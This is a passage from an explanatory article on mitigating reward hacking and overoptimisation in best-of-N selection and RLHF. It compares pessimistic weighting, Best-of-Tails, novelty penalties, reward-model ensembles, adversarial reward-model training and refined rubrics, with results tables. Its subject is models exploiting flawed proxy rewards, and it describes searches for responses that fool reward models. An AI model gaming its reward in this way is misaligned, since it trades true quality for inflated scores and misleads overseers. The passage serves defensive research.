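| MATH, best-of-8,192 | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

Pessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error overlap in all of them except GSM8K with OASST. Even there, pessimism mostly prevented harm, since its own gain of 0.9% is within the margin of error. The test setup also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

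Sriraman and Block propose a different variant of best-of-N, designed for win rates. They prove that it eliminates reward hacking and still has the best possible statistical guarantee, but warn that it may be too conservative in practice.

### Best-of-Tails

*Best-of-Tails* chooses between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. With scores scaled to between 0 and 1, the weight of a response is

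(1 + (α − 1) × r/β)^(1/(α−1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(r/β), the weight in soft best-of-N. At α = 2, it is linear in r. The program sets α from the √N highest scores, using a version of the Hill estimator to measure how closely they cluster near the maximum of 1. The closer they cluster, the closer α gets to 2. The paper calls such a distribution heavy-tailed, although here that means many responses score near the maximum, not that a few have enormous scores.

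According to the paper, the search needs strong weights to find the best responses when high scores are rare, but when many responses score near the maximum, strong weights bring little gain and greatly increase exposure to errors. In tests on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples, the adaptive rule reached a higher peak accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the declines of best-of-N. It also did well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where a reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward.

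Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, this formula has no threshold. In the maths example, even a tiny β would give good responses only twice the weight of ordinary ones at α = 2, and the average true reward could never exceed 0.489. This may partly explain why the linear rule stopped improving so early in these experiments.

*Best-of-Tails* doesn't need grades for individual prompts, but according to the paper, its tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can mislead when the scores form several groups. A more basic problem is that the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether the highest-scoring responses are correct.

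### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

A search can also subtract a penalty from the scores of individual responses that look unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) adapted a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, since bad predictions are a sign of novelty. They turned this reward into a penalty.

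They took the hidden state from one layer of a frozen reward model and trained a second network to predict it from the text. The training responses came from the base model and needed no grades. The second network learns to predict the hidden states of typical responses well, so a large error suggests an unusual response. The search then returns the response with the highest value of

proxy reward − penalty strength × squared prediction error

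The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model, with up to 512 samples. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it still works on unfamiliar prompts. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
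|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination was 9.6 points more accurate than the reward model alone at N = 512. But the penalty alone was almost as accurate as the combination, and on the two harder benchmarks it was more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical responses, much as a majority vote does, rather than from correcting the reward model's scores.

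Some of it may also come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, a long wrong solution had a near-top reward but lacked the required final-answer line. The penalty moved it almost to the bottom of 1,000 responses, while a short correct solution in the right format moved to the top.

Larger predictors unexpectedly gave lower accuracy than small ones despite having about half the prediction error, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well. Using a random network as the target, as the original exploration technique does, was much less effective than using the reward model's hidden states, with a best accuracy at N = 512 of 74.9% compared with 81.0%.

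The penalty fails when the typical response is wrong or the best one is unusual. On a problem that the base model nearly always gets wrong, the penalty could lower the score of a rare correct solution. It would also miss a polished but wrong solution that looks like ordinary text to the reward model.

### Ensembles of reward models

Disagreement between reward models is another sign that a score may be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed training several reward models and combining their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

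Suppose three reward models all give a good response 0.8, and give a polished but wrong one 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The wrong response wins if we rank by average score, 0.83 to 0.8, but the good one wins if we rank by lowest score, 0.8 to 0.5. The good response also wins if we subtract the variance once from the average, because the wrong response's variance of 0.056 lowers its score to 0.78. The lowest score won't be an overestimate as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the response.

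If all three reward models gave the wrong response a score of 1.0, as with the shared errors in the T5 experiments, no way of combining their scores would help. Taking the lowest score can also reject an excellent response when the reward models are right on average, because one of them may mistakenly score it low.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, whether developers fine-tune whole language models or only small added sets of weights. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points this out and argues for estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead. The prediction-error penalty of Yu and colleagues, a newer method of this kind, needs just one small additional network. But these methods have the same basic limit as ensembles, since a reward model can be confidently wrong about a familiar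 kind of response.

### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Adversarial training searches for responses that a reward model overrates and adds them to the model's training data. It tries to remove the model's errors, whereas penalties and ensembles work around them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Adv-RM, which looks for responses that the reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores much lower.

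Each such response becomes the rejected half of a new training pair. The preferred half is a response from the language model before RLHF. The researchers choose one with an above-average score so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer poor writing. In every pair, the current reward model scores the adversarial response higher, so the pair contradicts the model's ranking.

They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded.

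This shows that the new reward model resists that particular attack, but it may still overrate other responses. The search depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it will tend to miss errors that both share. It also treats strong disagreement as evidence of low quality without having a person check, so if an unusual response is excellent, training will wrongly lower its score. Yu and colleagues object more broadly to repairing reward models, arguing that people can collect examples of good responses but can't list every way to exploit a score.

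### Rubrics built from strong responses

Developers can also concentrate on the best responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse which errors matter most under an exponential tilt. They assume that the proxy rewards of base-model responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and so are the true rewards. If g(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy reward u, the tilt's average true reward is

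∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

The exponential gives the highest scores the most weight. With β = 0.2, the top tenth of proxy rewards gets 40% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets 0.4%, although the KL divergence is only 0.65 nats. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked the top tenth correctly and misjudged the rest still came close to the best possible result at a moderate KL divergence.

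But the base model rarely produces such responses. Stronger language models can supply them, but an ordinary reward model may then learn to recognise the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 responses from other models to the training data didn't help a Bradley-Terry reward model, although other groups have succeeded with far more data.

One way to limit the damage is to score responses with a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and a response meets the first and last criteria, it scores 4/6, or 0.67.

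Two excellent responses often get the same score. GPT-4.1 compares the two top-scoring responses from a pool, identifies how they differ, and adds or revises criteria to separate them. The program then scores the pool again and repeats the process. In one example about a patient with serious symptoms, only one of two tied responses mentioned urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 made that a requirement.

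Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 1,000 prompts. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from its weaker base version. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they added several other strong models for diversity.

| Rubric | Accuracy on high-reward pairs | Accuracy on low-reward pairs |
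|---|---|---|
| Initial, from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refinement helped more on the high-reward pairs, as intended, but even the best rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of them. Ties counted as errors, so a rubric that scored below 50% wasn't necessarily worse than guessing.

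The researchers then used the rubrics as rewards to train the weaker Qwen model. On medical prompts, its win rate against Qwen3-8B was 21.7% with the initial rubrics, 31.4% with rubrics refined on four great pairs, and 34.4% when the pairs were also diverse. On finance prompts, it was 37.2%, 48.9% and 49.6%. Diversity raised the win rate even though it slightly lowered accuracy on the high-reward pairs, so accuracy on those pairs can't be the only thing that affects the win rate.

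GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the win rates, so some of the improvement could come from learning its preferences. But scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

Refining the rubrics didn't remove overoptimisation. In longer training runs, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair. With the diverse, repeatedly refined rubrics, both measures stayed high for much longer but eventually declined.
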